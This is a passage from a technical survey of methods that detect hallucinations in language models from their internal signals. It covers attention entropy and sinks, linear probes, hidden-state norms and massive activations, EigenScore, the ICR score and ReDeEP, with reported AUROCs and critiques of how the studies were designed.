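In its simplest form, HeadEntropy needs no training. It averages this number over all heads and answer tokens, and treats a high value as a sign of error. Its AUROC averaged 0.736 over five models and five datasets, but varied widely by model. It was 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models, 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B and only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B.

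Ostmeier and colleagues leave open why the Llama result was weak. One possible cause is that the Qwen3 and Gemma models wrote out long reasoning before answering and the Llama model did not. On three of the datasets, the researchers stopped generation at 768 tokens and excluded truncated answers from the training data but not the test data. If truncated answers count as wrong in the test data, the score may partly detect reasoning that ran too long.

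Fitting a logistic regression with a coefficient for each head, instead of taking a plain average, raised AUROC to 0.867 on the datasets used for fitting, level with a hidden-state probe at 0.868. Both lost accuracy on other datasets. The fitted version also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs of 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA, so that model's heads carry a signal that the plain average loses.

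More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measure how much attention entropy varies between layers. At each step of a solution, they average the entropy over the heads in each layer, then take the standard deviation of those averages, which they call dispersion. For example, three layers averaging 1, 2 and 3 nats would have a dispersion of 0.82 nats. They tested two small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, using dispersion and other summaries of attention as inputs to a logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.70, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for features based on output probabilities.

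These scores combine all the attention features, so they do not show how much dispersion contributes. One of the tests had only 254 problems. One feature is the peak entropy during a solution, which tends to be higher in longer solutions because they have more steps and more tokens to spread attention weight over. If wrong solutions run longer, some of the signal comes from length.

### Diffuse or collapsed attention

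These methods differ on whether diffuse or concentrated attention indicates hallucination. Aiersilan and HeadEntropy treat diffuse attention as the warning sign. In van Dijk's data, the average difference between correct and incorrect answers varied by head, but at the extremes, incorrect answers had more concentrated attention. More and Pawar's regression gave mean and maximum entropy opposite signs, with a high maximum predicting failure.

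Other studies also report mixed results. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found more diffuse attention in hallucinated answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but little or no change in Phi and Qwen models. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) found slightly more diffuse attention over an image when two vision-language models produced hallucinated words. The differences were so small that the scale was multiplied by 1,000 to plot them, and some layers showed the opposite pattern.

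On collapsed attention, *SAGE* (2026) reports that punctuation in the output of vision-language models attracts a lot of attention and often comes shortly before a hallucination. But punctuation is frequent in any text and also comes shortly before many correct words, so the finding means little without comparing how often hallucinations and correct words follow it.

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B showed the clearest separation in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, but HeadEntropy's plain average performed close to chance on it. The pattern was reversed for Qwen models.

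Answer length could explain part of this result. As a text grows, the same attention head can look more diffuse by entropy and more concentrated by divergence. Van Dijk used divergence, and the incorrect answers in the length check were longer. Length is especially likely to affect the finding about extreme values. TriviaQA answers had at most 32 tokens, so the 99th percentile of an answer's values is practically its maximum, and a longer answer has more chances to produce an extreme value.

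A method's scores also depend on which tokens it reads. Van Dijk found higher divergence on names and numbers than on stop words and punctuation. An answer that consists only of a name will therefore tend to have a higher average divergence than one that puts the name in a full sentence, whether or not the answer is correct. Van Dijk also argues that the most extreme values mark factual tokens, because 73% of the words in the top 1% were named entities. This is weak evidence, because named entities made up 67% of all the words in the sample, and the top 1% of 1,445 words is only about 15 words.

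The task also matters, as the gap between HaluEval and the other datasets suggests. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compared an attention score with hidden-state scores. On the most severe errors, the attention score was the best detector for history (AUROC 0.75) and counting (0.65), while hidden-state scores did better on maths (0.92). The best layer to read depended more on the subject than on the score.

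Entropy depends heavily on attention sinks. A sink is a token, often the first in the sequence, that receives much attention although it carries little meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and weight placed on a sink with a small value vector adds little to the head's output.

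Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. Its entropy is 0.79 nats. If it puts 0.5 on the first token instead, the entropy rises to 3.00, even though the rest is still spread evenly. A head that puts 0.9 on the one token containing the answer, and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, also has an entropy of 0.79. Low entropy can therefore mean that most of a head's weight is on the evidence or that most of it is on a first token unrelated to the answer.

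Attention sinks take a few layers to form. In Llama-2-7B, the first token receives little attention in the initial layers. Its attention weight jumps around layer 2, as does the norm of its hidden state, which is related to the very large coordinates known as massive activations. This sink therefore affects entropy averaged over all layers but mostly spares first-layer entropy like Aiersilan's.

Attention sinks are probably the best explanation for why researchers find evidence in both directions, but none of these studies tested it. A direct test would leave out the sink tokens, rescale the remaining weights and recompute the entropy. For now, it is hard to justify a fixed rule that diffuse attention means hallucination, or that concentrated attention does. A probe that learns a sign for each head avoids choosing between these rules, but it needs labelled answers for the model being probed.

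### SinkProbe

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the sinks themselves as the signal. Their method, SinkProbe, gives every token in every head a sink score, which is the average weight that the token receives from itself and all later tokens. With T tokens numbered from 1, and Aᵤᵢ for the weight that token u gives to token i, the score is

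sᵢ = (Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + A_Tᵢ) / (T − i + 1).

The paper's denominator is T − i, which gives the same count if the numbering starts from 0. The following example has three tokens, and its last row is for a later comparison.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights given by token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Weights given by token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Weights given by token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
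| Sink score | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Sink score minus self-attention | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0 |

SinkProbe sorts the sink scores in each head and keeps the k largest, without recording which tokens they belong to. It feeds the scores from all heads and layers into a logistic regression. With k = 10, this gives 6,720 inputs for Llama-3.2-3B. When trained with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, the probe kept between 38 and 228 of them, depending on the dataset.

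The largest score in a head nearly always belongs to a token in the prompt, usually the marker that opens the sequence. Further down the ranking, more of the scores belong to tokens in the answer, especially in maths problems. Most of the top-ranked tokens are special markers, spaces, punctuation and simple formatting, in both hallucinated and correct answers.

Some of these tokens may not be sinks in the usual sense. The last token's score is the weight it gives to itself, because no later token exists. In the table, token 3 outranks token 2 for this reason alone. Scores for tokens near the end of an answer average only a few values, so these tokens can reach the top k without attracting lasting attention. This could explain part of the shift from prompt to answer among the lower ranks.

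Sink scores, like other scores based on attention weights, leave out value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues argue that their probe relies mainly on sinks with unusually large value vectors, which affect the computation. For the tokens that mattered to the probe, they compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers, layer by layer. On two datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients were also largest.

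This evidence is indirect. Two quantities can peak in the same layers without one depending on the other, and in some layers these two diverged. Ogasa and Arase's probe gained little from accounting for value-vector length, although it used different features. The researchers describe the signal as correlational and have not tested whether changing the sinks would change how often a model hallucinates.

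Across four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, with wrong answers counted as hallucinations. It had the highest score in 23 of the 28 combinations, but in most of these its lead over the next method was about 0.01 or less, often smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds. With Phi-3.5 on open-domain questions, for example, it scored 0.821 and the runner-up 0.820. Its reported scores also use the best of nine values of k for each combination, an advantage that the lookback ratio and TOHA did not have. SinkProbe is a simple method that does about as well as the best attention-based alternatives, but this evidence does not show that it is clearly better. It would also have little signal to use in architectures designed to avoid attention sinks.

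### Which other scores depend on sinks

Binkowski and colleagues also argue that several earlier detectors depend on attention sinks, though their designers did not intend this. The links between these detectors and sinks vary greatly in strength.

The closest is to LapEigvals, which Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had introduced a year earlier. It treats a head's attention map as a graph in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix D − A, where A holds the attention weights and D has the average attention that each token receives on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No token can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal of D − A is zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries:

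eigenvalue for token i = sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ.

Each eigenvalue is exactly the token's sink score minus its self-attention, as in the last row of the table above. However, LapEigvals does not necessarily use the strongest sinks, because it keeps only the k largest eigenvalues in each head. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never above 0. That eigenvalue will usually not be among the k largest unless k is close to the number of tokens, so much of the signal must come from other tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.89 on six question-answering datasets.

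LLM-Check, a detector from 2024, computes its attention score by averaging the logarithm of the attention weight each token gives itself. The sum of these logarithms exactly equals the log-determinant of the attention map. A token that gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink has at most 0.1 left for itself, so strong sinks limit how high the score can be. Giving 0.9 to a relevant word in the document would limit it just as much, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a sink.

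Researchers also disagree about the direction of this score. According to Binkowski and colleagues, the developers of LLM-Check saw less self-attention in hallucinated answers, whereas *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* reports more in most heads of two models. The score's reported performance also varies widely. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the LapEigvals paper gives an AUROC of 0.589 and the SinkProbe paper 0.770. The two papers used different sampling temperatures and different models to label the answers, which may or may not explain a gap this large.

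The links to the lookback ratio and TOHA are looser still, and no formula converts one into the other. A sink among the answer's tokens takes weight from the source, which lowers the lookback ratio. A sink in the prompt can raise that ratio and lower TOHA's divergence without making the answer better grounded. The detectors' similar scores are consistent with a shared signal, but that signal could also be something simpler, such as answer length or question difficulty.

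### Entropy over the vocabulary

Some probes called entropy-based do not use attention weights. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of each layer's next-token prediction. It obtains these predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last layer. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the entropy is low when one token is much more probable than the rest.

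The two kinds of entropy can vary independently. A head may attend to a single earlier token while the layer still spreads probability over many possible next tokens, or attend to many earlier tokens when the layer already gives one next token most of the probability. Vocabulary entropy also avoids one of the problems with length, because the vocabulary size, and therefore the maximum entropy, is the same for every answer.

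TriLens takes three readings in each layer, from the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward module and the residual stream. This gives 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. A small neural network trained on them had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four question-answering datasets. It beat the ICR Probe, a detector that tracks updates to the residual stream, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.12 AUROC. The attention score from LLM-Check never exceeded an AUROC of 0.60.

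Reading the attention and feed-forward modules separately seems to help. A linear classifier averaged 0.814 with the residual stream alone and 0.878 with all three readings, while using the residual-stream reading three times gave almost the same result as using it once. The most informative layer varied by model and dataset, and on TriviaQA it was near the end of the model. As in Aiersilan's test, the HaluEval answers came with the benchmark, so the high scores there do not show how well TriLens would do on answers that a model writes itself.

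A single module's output is only one addition to the residual stream, so the probabilities decoded from it are not a prediction the model makes. The final normalisation also rescales small and large outputs to the same size, so the entropy reflects how strongly the output favours particular tokens, but not how much the module changed the stream.

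## Hidden states: directions, norms and change across layers

TriLens turns each vector into next-token probabilities before it measures anything. Most hidden-state probes instead use the vector's coordinates directly, relying on its direction, its length, or how it changes from one layer to the next.

A linear probe's score, w · h + b, measures how far the hidden state h lies along a learned direction w.

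The length, or norm, combines all d coordinates and ignores their signs:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²).

The change at layer l is itself a vector, Δ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁, with its own length. Researchers also measure how far the state turns, usually by cosine distance:

1 − (hₗ · hₗ₋₁) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₋₁‖).

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The states (4, 3) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so no rule based on length could separate them. Their scores are 1 and −1, which the logistic formula converts to 0.73 and 0.27, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the first. If a layer moved a token from (3, 4) to (4, 3), its length would not change, but Δ would have a length of 1.41 and the cosine distance would be 0.04.

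A linear probe's output depends partly on the length of the hidden state. The state (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3) but is twice as long, so it scores 2 instead of 1 and the probability rises to 0.88.

### Linear probes, from whole statements to single tokens

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced SAPLMA in 2023, and later work followed its pattern. After the model processes a statement, a classifier trained on true and false examples uses the last token's hidden state to predict whether the statement is true. The classifier is a small neural network, so SAPLMA is not strictly a linear probe.

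The extra flexibility seems to add little. Aiersilan fitted both kinds of classifier at every layer of three models, and their best AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 on each of four datasets. The linear probe scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval and the synthetic statements. True and false answers are therefore close to linearly separable in this data. The scores are probably too high, because the answers came with the benchmarks, each test split had about 80 items, and each score is from the best of roughly 30 layers. They also don't measure accuracy at a fixed threshold. On Llama's synthetic statements, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 93%.

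*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a much more modest result. It projects each answer's hidden state onto a single direction that contrasts correct with incorrect answers. On 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from a science exam benchmark, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this projection had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. If the scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with the same spread, this AUROC means their averages are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, so the two groups overlap heavily.

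Obeso and colleagues score every token instead of whole answers, which lets a system flag an invented name as the model produces it. The table compares their linear probe with the best of three uncertainty scores: perplexity, next-token entropy and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

| Test set | Llama 8B: best uncertainty score | Llama 8B: linear probe | Llama 70B: best uncertainty score | Llama 70B: linear probe |
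|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual responses) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical responses) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe had a clear advantage on long responses, but on the smaller model, simple uncertainty scores did slightly better on short answers and maths.

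The researchers also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted in the layers below the probe, which raised AUROC on LongFact to 0.894 and 0.905. But adapters also change the model itself. In pairwise comparisons of response quality, the adapted 8B model beat the original only 35.9% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8%, with an AUROC of 0.890.

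Probes with good AUROCs still miss many hallucinations. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported entities, the plain linear probe caught 59% of hallucinated entities on LongFact for the smaller model and 65% for the larger one. Obeso and colleagues also used an adapter-based probe to make the 70B model abstain whenever any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and correct ones from about 21 to 10.

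### Where in the network the signal peaks

*Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs* (2026) is the most direct study of which layers carry the strongest hallucination signal. It fitted a separate linear probe at each layer, using 256 question-and-answer examples from TruthfulQA and 256 from CommonsenseQA, and repeated the experiment five times. The best layer was between 16 and 19 out of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (57% to 68% of the model's depth) and between 8 and 10 out of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B (50% to 63%). Two runs on Qwen2.5-7B also peaked at layers 16 to 19. The study summarises these results as a peak at 50% to 70% of depth.

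Aiersilan's results fit this fairly well. Excluding the synthetic statements, where several layers tie at or near a perfect score, the linear probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral (41% to 56% of the model's depth) and at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen (68% to 71%). In both studies, the signal peaks later in Qwen than in Llama. Probes plausibly work best in the middle layers because these have already combined the question with the answer, while the last layers are more specialised for choosing the next token.

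However, both studies used supplied answers. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) tested two fixed layers of Llama-3-8B on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. A probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.638 at the midpoint. The test split had only about 120 questions, so this gap could easily be chance, but the result doesn't favour the middle layer. The token-level probe of Obeso and colleagues also works well at 95% of depth. So 50% to 70% of depth is a sensible range to try first, but the best layer still has to be found by testing on the model and task in question.

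Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, use every layer instead of choosing one. Their method, CLAP, takes the hidden state of the end-of-response token at each layer and compresses it to 128 numbers. A small transformer then processes the layers as a sequence, learning how much weight to give each one, and a linear classifier produces the score.

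CLAP's gains are small. Across five models, its average AUROC was 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points above that of a linear probe on the last layer. This comparison may favour CLAP, since the last layer is often not the best one. On a different dataset from the one used in training, CLAP did 1.3% to 3.6% better for four models than the single layer that had done best on validation data, but 1.6% worse for Llama-3.1-8B.

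The attention between layers may not be what helps CLAP, either. With Llama-7B, a simpler probe that joined the compressed states end to end and applied a linear classifier scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with CLAP's 0.820 and 0.866. CLAP did slightly better when both probes were transferred to questions about which country a city is in, but neither scored above 0.58.

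### Is the norm a detector on its own?

The length, or norm, of the residual stream at each layer measures the size of the combined output of earlier modules. The norm of the feed-forward output measures how much that module adds. Researchers think feed-forward modules retrieve knowledge stored in the weights, so an unusually large output might indicate that an answer comes from training data instead of the supplied document.

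Evidence that the norm alone can detect hallucinations is very weak. Singh and colleagues include both norms among their eighteen signals but report only combined scores. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) links hallucination to abnormal spikes or drops in activation, but it gives its classifier the whole hidden state, so its results cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of direction. Badu lists growth in the residual norm as a baseline but gives no score for it in the main comparison. Published AUROCs for a norm-only detector are hard to find, so the idea remains a plausible hypothesis.

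What a vector's length indicates also depends on whether the probe measures it before or after normalisation. Without its learned factors, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a state with 4,096 coordinates has a length of 64. The learned factors then stretch some coordinates more than others. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* that the resulting length stays between fixed limits once any learned constant offset is removed. Under RMSNorm, the remaining variation depends on the original vector's direction, so a norm taken after normalisation measures direction.

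### Massive activations

Hidden states vary in length before normalisation, but for some tokens a few coordinates determine almost all of the length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early modules add values to a few coordinates, and these values can be several orders of magnitude larger than normal. Since the residual stream is a running sum, they persist through the middle layers until modules near the end add similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward module of layer 2 adds them and that of layer 31 cancels them. The layers where linear probes tend to work best are within this range.

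Massive activations depend more on a token's position than on its meaning. In each of seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced them in the first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in the text. The main exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and newlines.

A state with coordinates (1000, 1, −1, 2) has a norm (length) of 1000.003. Doubling the last three coordinates increases the norm only to 1000.012, so the norm carries almost no information about them.

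This can make an average norm reflect text length. If the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 10, the average is 19.9 for a text of 100 tokens and 15.0 for one of 200. Leaving out the prompt removes the first token but not the delimiters in the answer. A probe that reads only the last token could therefore get a very different norm depending on whether the answer ends with a full stop.

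The size of massive activations also depends on how developers train the model. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it, while perplexity barely differed, at 10.1 and 10.4. A norm threshold chosen for one model is therefore unlikely to suit another, even if they predict text about equally well.

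Normalising first helps, but the choice of method matters. RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, −1, 2) into roughly (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004), which removes the extreme value but leaves the same coordinate dominant. Different tokens with massive activations therefore become nearly the same vector, and their cosine similarity approaches 1 whatever the tokens mean.

Standardising each coordinate separately means subtracting its average over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this before fitting a linear probe, because the usual penalty on large weights treats all weights alike. Without standardisation, a coordinate that varies by hundreds can strongly affect the score with a tiny weight, so it incurs little penalty whether or not it is useful. After standardisation, the same influence on the score incurs the same penalty for every coordinate. The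 finished probe is no slower, because the scaling can be folded into w, leaving a single weighted sum.

Mahalanobis distance takes this further by also allowing for correlations between coordinates. For each class c (true or false), with average state μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

D²(c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The detector scores an answer by whether its hidden state is closer to that of the typical true answer or the typical false one. Among measures with good test results, this is the closest to a norm, though it needs labels and depends on direction as well as length. In *Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs*, the detector was competitive with the linear probe on TruthfulQA, but on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-1.5B it scored 0.680 and the linear probe scored 0.786.

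### EigenScore and spread across sampled answers

EigenScore comes from a 2024 method called INSIDE. If a model gives different answers each time it gets the same question, their hidden states should be more spread out. Aiersilan's version samples K = 10 answers, takes the last token's state for each, and computes

EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ / D + αI).

Each row of X is one answer's state minus the average over the answers, and D is the number of coordinates in each state. The determinant multiplies the spreads along each independent direction. Adding α = 0.001 to the diagonal, through the identity matrix I, keeps the determinant from being zero.

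For two answers with hidden states (4, 3) and (3, 4), the raw EigenScore is −7.60. If both answers had the same state, it would be −13.82, so a higher score means more disagreement. But doubling the states to (8, 6) and (6, 8) raises the score to −6.21, although the angle between them is the same. Raw EigenScore therefore depends on vector length as well as disagreement, and massive activations could affect it if they occur at the token and layer it uses.

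In Aiersilan's tests, EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.433 to 0.529, which is about chance, because of the test design. Each question came with one true and one false answer, but EigenScore used only fresh answers sampled from the question. The true and false answers should therefore get about the same score, so the result provides almost no evidence about how well the method works.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is a fairer test because the models write the answers that the detectors judge. More access to a model's internals raised the best scores, but the gains were not consistent. Li and colleagues also found that collecting the evidence often takes most of the computation a detector needs. EigenScore, for example, has to generate ten more answers. It also tends to miss errors that a model makes consistently, because ten copies of the same wrong answer have almost no spread.

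*PARALLAX* describes a supervised alternative to EigenScore that computes the variance of each coordinate over ten answers and gives all the variances to a logistic probe. This keeps information about which coordinates vary, which EigenScore loses by reducing the variation to one number.

### Steps and turns between layers

Other probes follow a single answer through the layers. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) decodes the last token's state at each layer to see when the output token becomes probable. In correct answers, the output token's probability tends to jump in the later layers, after the model has processed the question. Hallucinated answers often have no clear jump, and the output token may already be present before the model has finished processing the question.

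Jeong and colleagues first project the hidden states onto a few directions that distinguish the most probable next token from its closest alternatives, which removes movement irrelevant to that choice. They then measure the length and turning angle of each step, along with the sizes of the attention and feed-forward contributions, and a small recurrent network scores the sequence of measurements. On HaluEval, with five models writing their own answers, AUROC was 0.617 to 0.765 for question answering but only 0.518 to 0.581 for dialogue.

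The researchers also tried to correct answers by finding the most suspicious step, going back to that token and limiting the step's size during regeneration. In question answering with a Llama 3 model, the hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 7.7%. However, they regenerated only answers already labelled as hallucinated. Any second attempt would fix some of those, and correct answers could not get worse because they were never regenerated, so the drop overstates what the method would achieve in use.

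Badu's method, PoP, combines the cosine distance between adjacent layers with a learned summary of the hidden states. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.755, compared with 0.661 for a probe on the last layer. This is some evidence for using several layers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changes between layers, because PoP also uses the states.

### The ICR score

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure which kind of module produces each change in a token's hidden state. The update to token i at a layer is Δxᵢ = aᵢ + mᵢ, where aᵢ comes from attention and mᵢ from the feed-forward module. A simple comparison of their sizes could mislead, because the feed-forward module takes the attention output as part of its input, so mᵢ may partly repeat what attention has just added.

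They instead test whether the update points towards the tokens that received attention. For each token j in the context, they compute the projection

pᵢⱼ = (Δxᵢ · xⱼ) / ‖xⱼ‖,

and apply a softmax, which gives a distribution P over tokens. A second distribution, A, contains the attention weights averaged over heads. The ICR score, short for Information Contribution to Residual Stream, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, calculated over the tokens with the most attention:

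ICR = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(A ‖ M), where M = (P + A) / 2.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. If attention gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the projections give them 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.53. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward module did.

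The formula above follows the paper's text, but the printed equation divides by ‖xᵢ‖, the norm of the token being updated, which is the same for every j. Under that equation, a first token with 100 times the usual norm would have a projection 100 times as large at the same angle, so massive activations could largely determine P.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the score is low in the first few layers, peaks around layers 10 to 15 and falls again after layer 21. The pattern is similar on four datasets. On HaluEval, the layer 11 score alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.769. The full ICR Probe averages the score over tokens at each layer and feeds these averages into a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. The table gives the probe's AUROC first and SAPLMA's second.

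| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

The ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in ten of the twelve cases, and by about 0.025 on average over all twelve. That is a good result for a probe with so few inputs, since SAPLMA uses thousands of coordinates. Its performance also dropped slightly less on datasets it wasn't trained on, by an average of 8.6% compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. TriLens later beat the ICR Probe by a much wider margin.

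It is less certain that the score shows which module drives an update. An attention head multiplies value vectors by its output matrix before passing them on, so even an update that comes entirely from attention may not point towards the hidden states of the attended tokens. Averaging over heads also discards the differences between them.

An ablation on Gemma-2 raises the same doubt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a uniform distribution, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06 and stayed above 0.77 on all four datasets. Most of the signal therefore comes from how evenly the update projects onto the context tokens, rather than from comparing that projection with attention. The ICR Probe detects hallucinations reasonably well, but a high score is weak evidence that the answer came from the feed-forward module and the stored knowledge it is thought to retrieve.

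## Signals that content comes from memory

Several detectors, including the ICR Probe, are based on the assumption that attention brings in text from the prompt, while feed-forward modules retrieve stored knowledge. If that division holds, a probe could detect content that comes from the model's memory.

### Two meanings of "memorised"

In research on retrieved documents, "memorised" means the model answered from stored (parametric) knowledge instead of the document. In research on privacy and copyright, it means the model reproduces or recognises a particular text from its training data. For example, a model can correctly state that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics without being able to reproduce any article about them.

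Neither meaning implies that the content is false. *FACTUM* describes a report that correctly puts a standard adult dose at 100 mg a day but cites a document that gives 10 mg. The dose presumably comes from memory, and only the citation is wrong. In an example of the other meaning, from *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-2 with "Egypt El Salvador Equatorial Guinea Eritrea", and it continued with an alphabetical list of countries that closely matched the original web page. The part of the list printed in the paper is accurate apart from an entry for the "Fare Islands".

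A model can also answer falsely because it fails to recall a fact stored in its weights. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* queried Llama-2-7B about the same fact in different wordings. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked what Barrow's professional field was, it answered that this was unclear from the biographical information provided. The study decoded the hidden states at each layer. At the layer where the correct word most often ranked first, it did so in 78% of successful recalls but only 31% of failed ones.

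### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detector that most later work on source and memory builds on. The detector assumes the supplied document is correct and relevant, and computes separate scores for the model's use of the document and its use of memory.

The external-context score comes from copying heads, which tend to make the token they attend to more likely as the next output. One can find these heads by multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding matrix. The product gives how much attending to each token raises the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In a copying head, attending to "Mars" raises the logit of "Mars".

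The usual test measures the share of the product's eigenvalues that are positive. This takes a lot of computation, so ReDeEP estimates the share from the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, and rough bounds on where the eigenvalues lie. The trace is an imprecise measure, since eigenvalues of 10, −1 and −1 have a positive sum although most are negative. The published ranking also uses the trace's absolute value. Taken literally, this would rank a head that strongly suppresses the attended token as highly as one that copies it.

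For each selected head, ReDeEP averages the final-layer hidden states of the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention. The external-context score, E, is the cosine similarity between that average and the final-layer state of the current answer token. *FACTUM*'s similarity score is a later variant of the same idea.

This is meant to capture more than source attention does. GPT-4o checked hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7B and judged that the model had attended to the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases. In those cases, the model had apparently failed to carry the information from the passage through to its output.

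The parametric-knowledge score, P, comes from the feed-forward modules. ReDeEP applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after a module, which gives two sets of next-token probabilities. P is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, so it is high when the module changes the prediction a lot. The hallucination score for a token is

H = α · (sum of P over selected layers) − β · (sum of E over selected heads),

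where α and β are positive, and the answer's score is the average over its tokens.

In this example, the document puts the 2024 Games on Mars, and "Mars" and "Paris" are the only candidates for the next token. The numbers below are invented, for one head and one feed-forward module, with α = 1 and β = 0.6.

| Output | E | Probability of "Mars" before and after the module | P | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
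| "Paris" | 0.3 | 0.80 → 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| "Mars" | 0.7 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.003 | −0.42 |
| "Mars" | 0.7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.19 | −0.23 |

"Paris" correctly gets the highest hallucination score. But P is the same in the first and last rows, although the feed-forward module moves the prediction away from the document in one and towards it in the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so P measures how much a module changes the prediction but not in which direction. Only the external-context score distinguishes the two rows.

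### Results on RAGTruth and elsewhere

ReDeEP also has a faster version that works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it uses attention to pick a chunk of the source, then compares the two with a separate text-embedding model. Its external-context score therefore depends only partly on the model's internals. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth, and the single-score columns come from the token version.

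| Model | P only | E only | Both, by token | Both, by chunk | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
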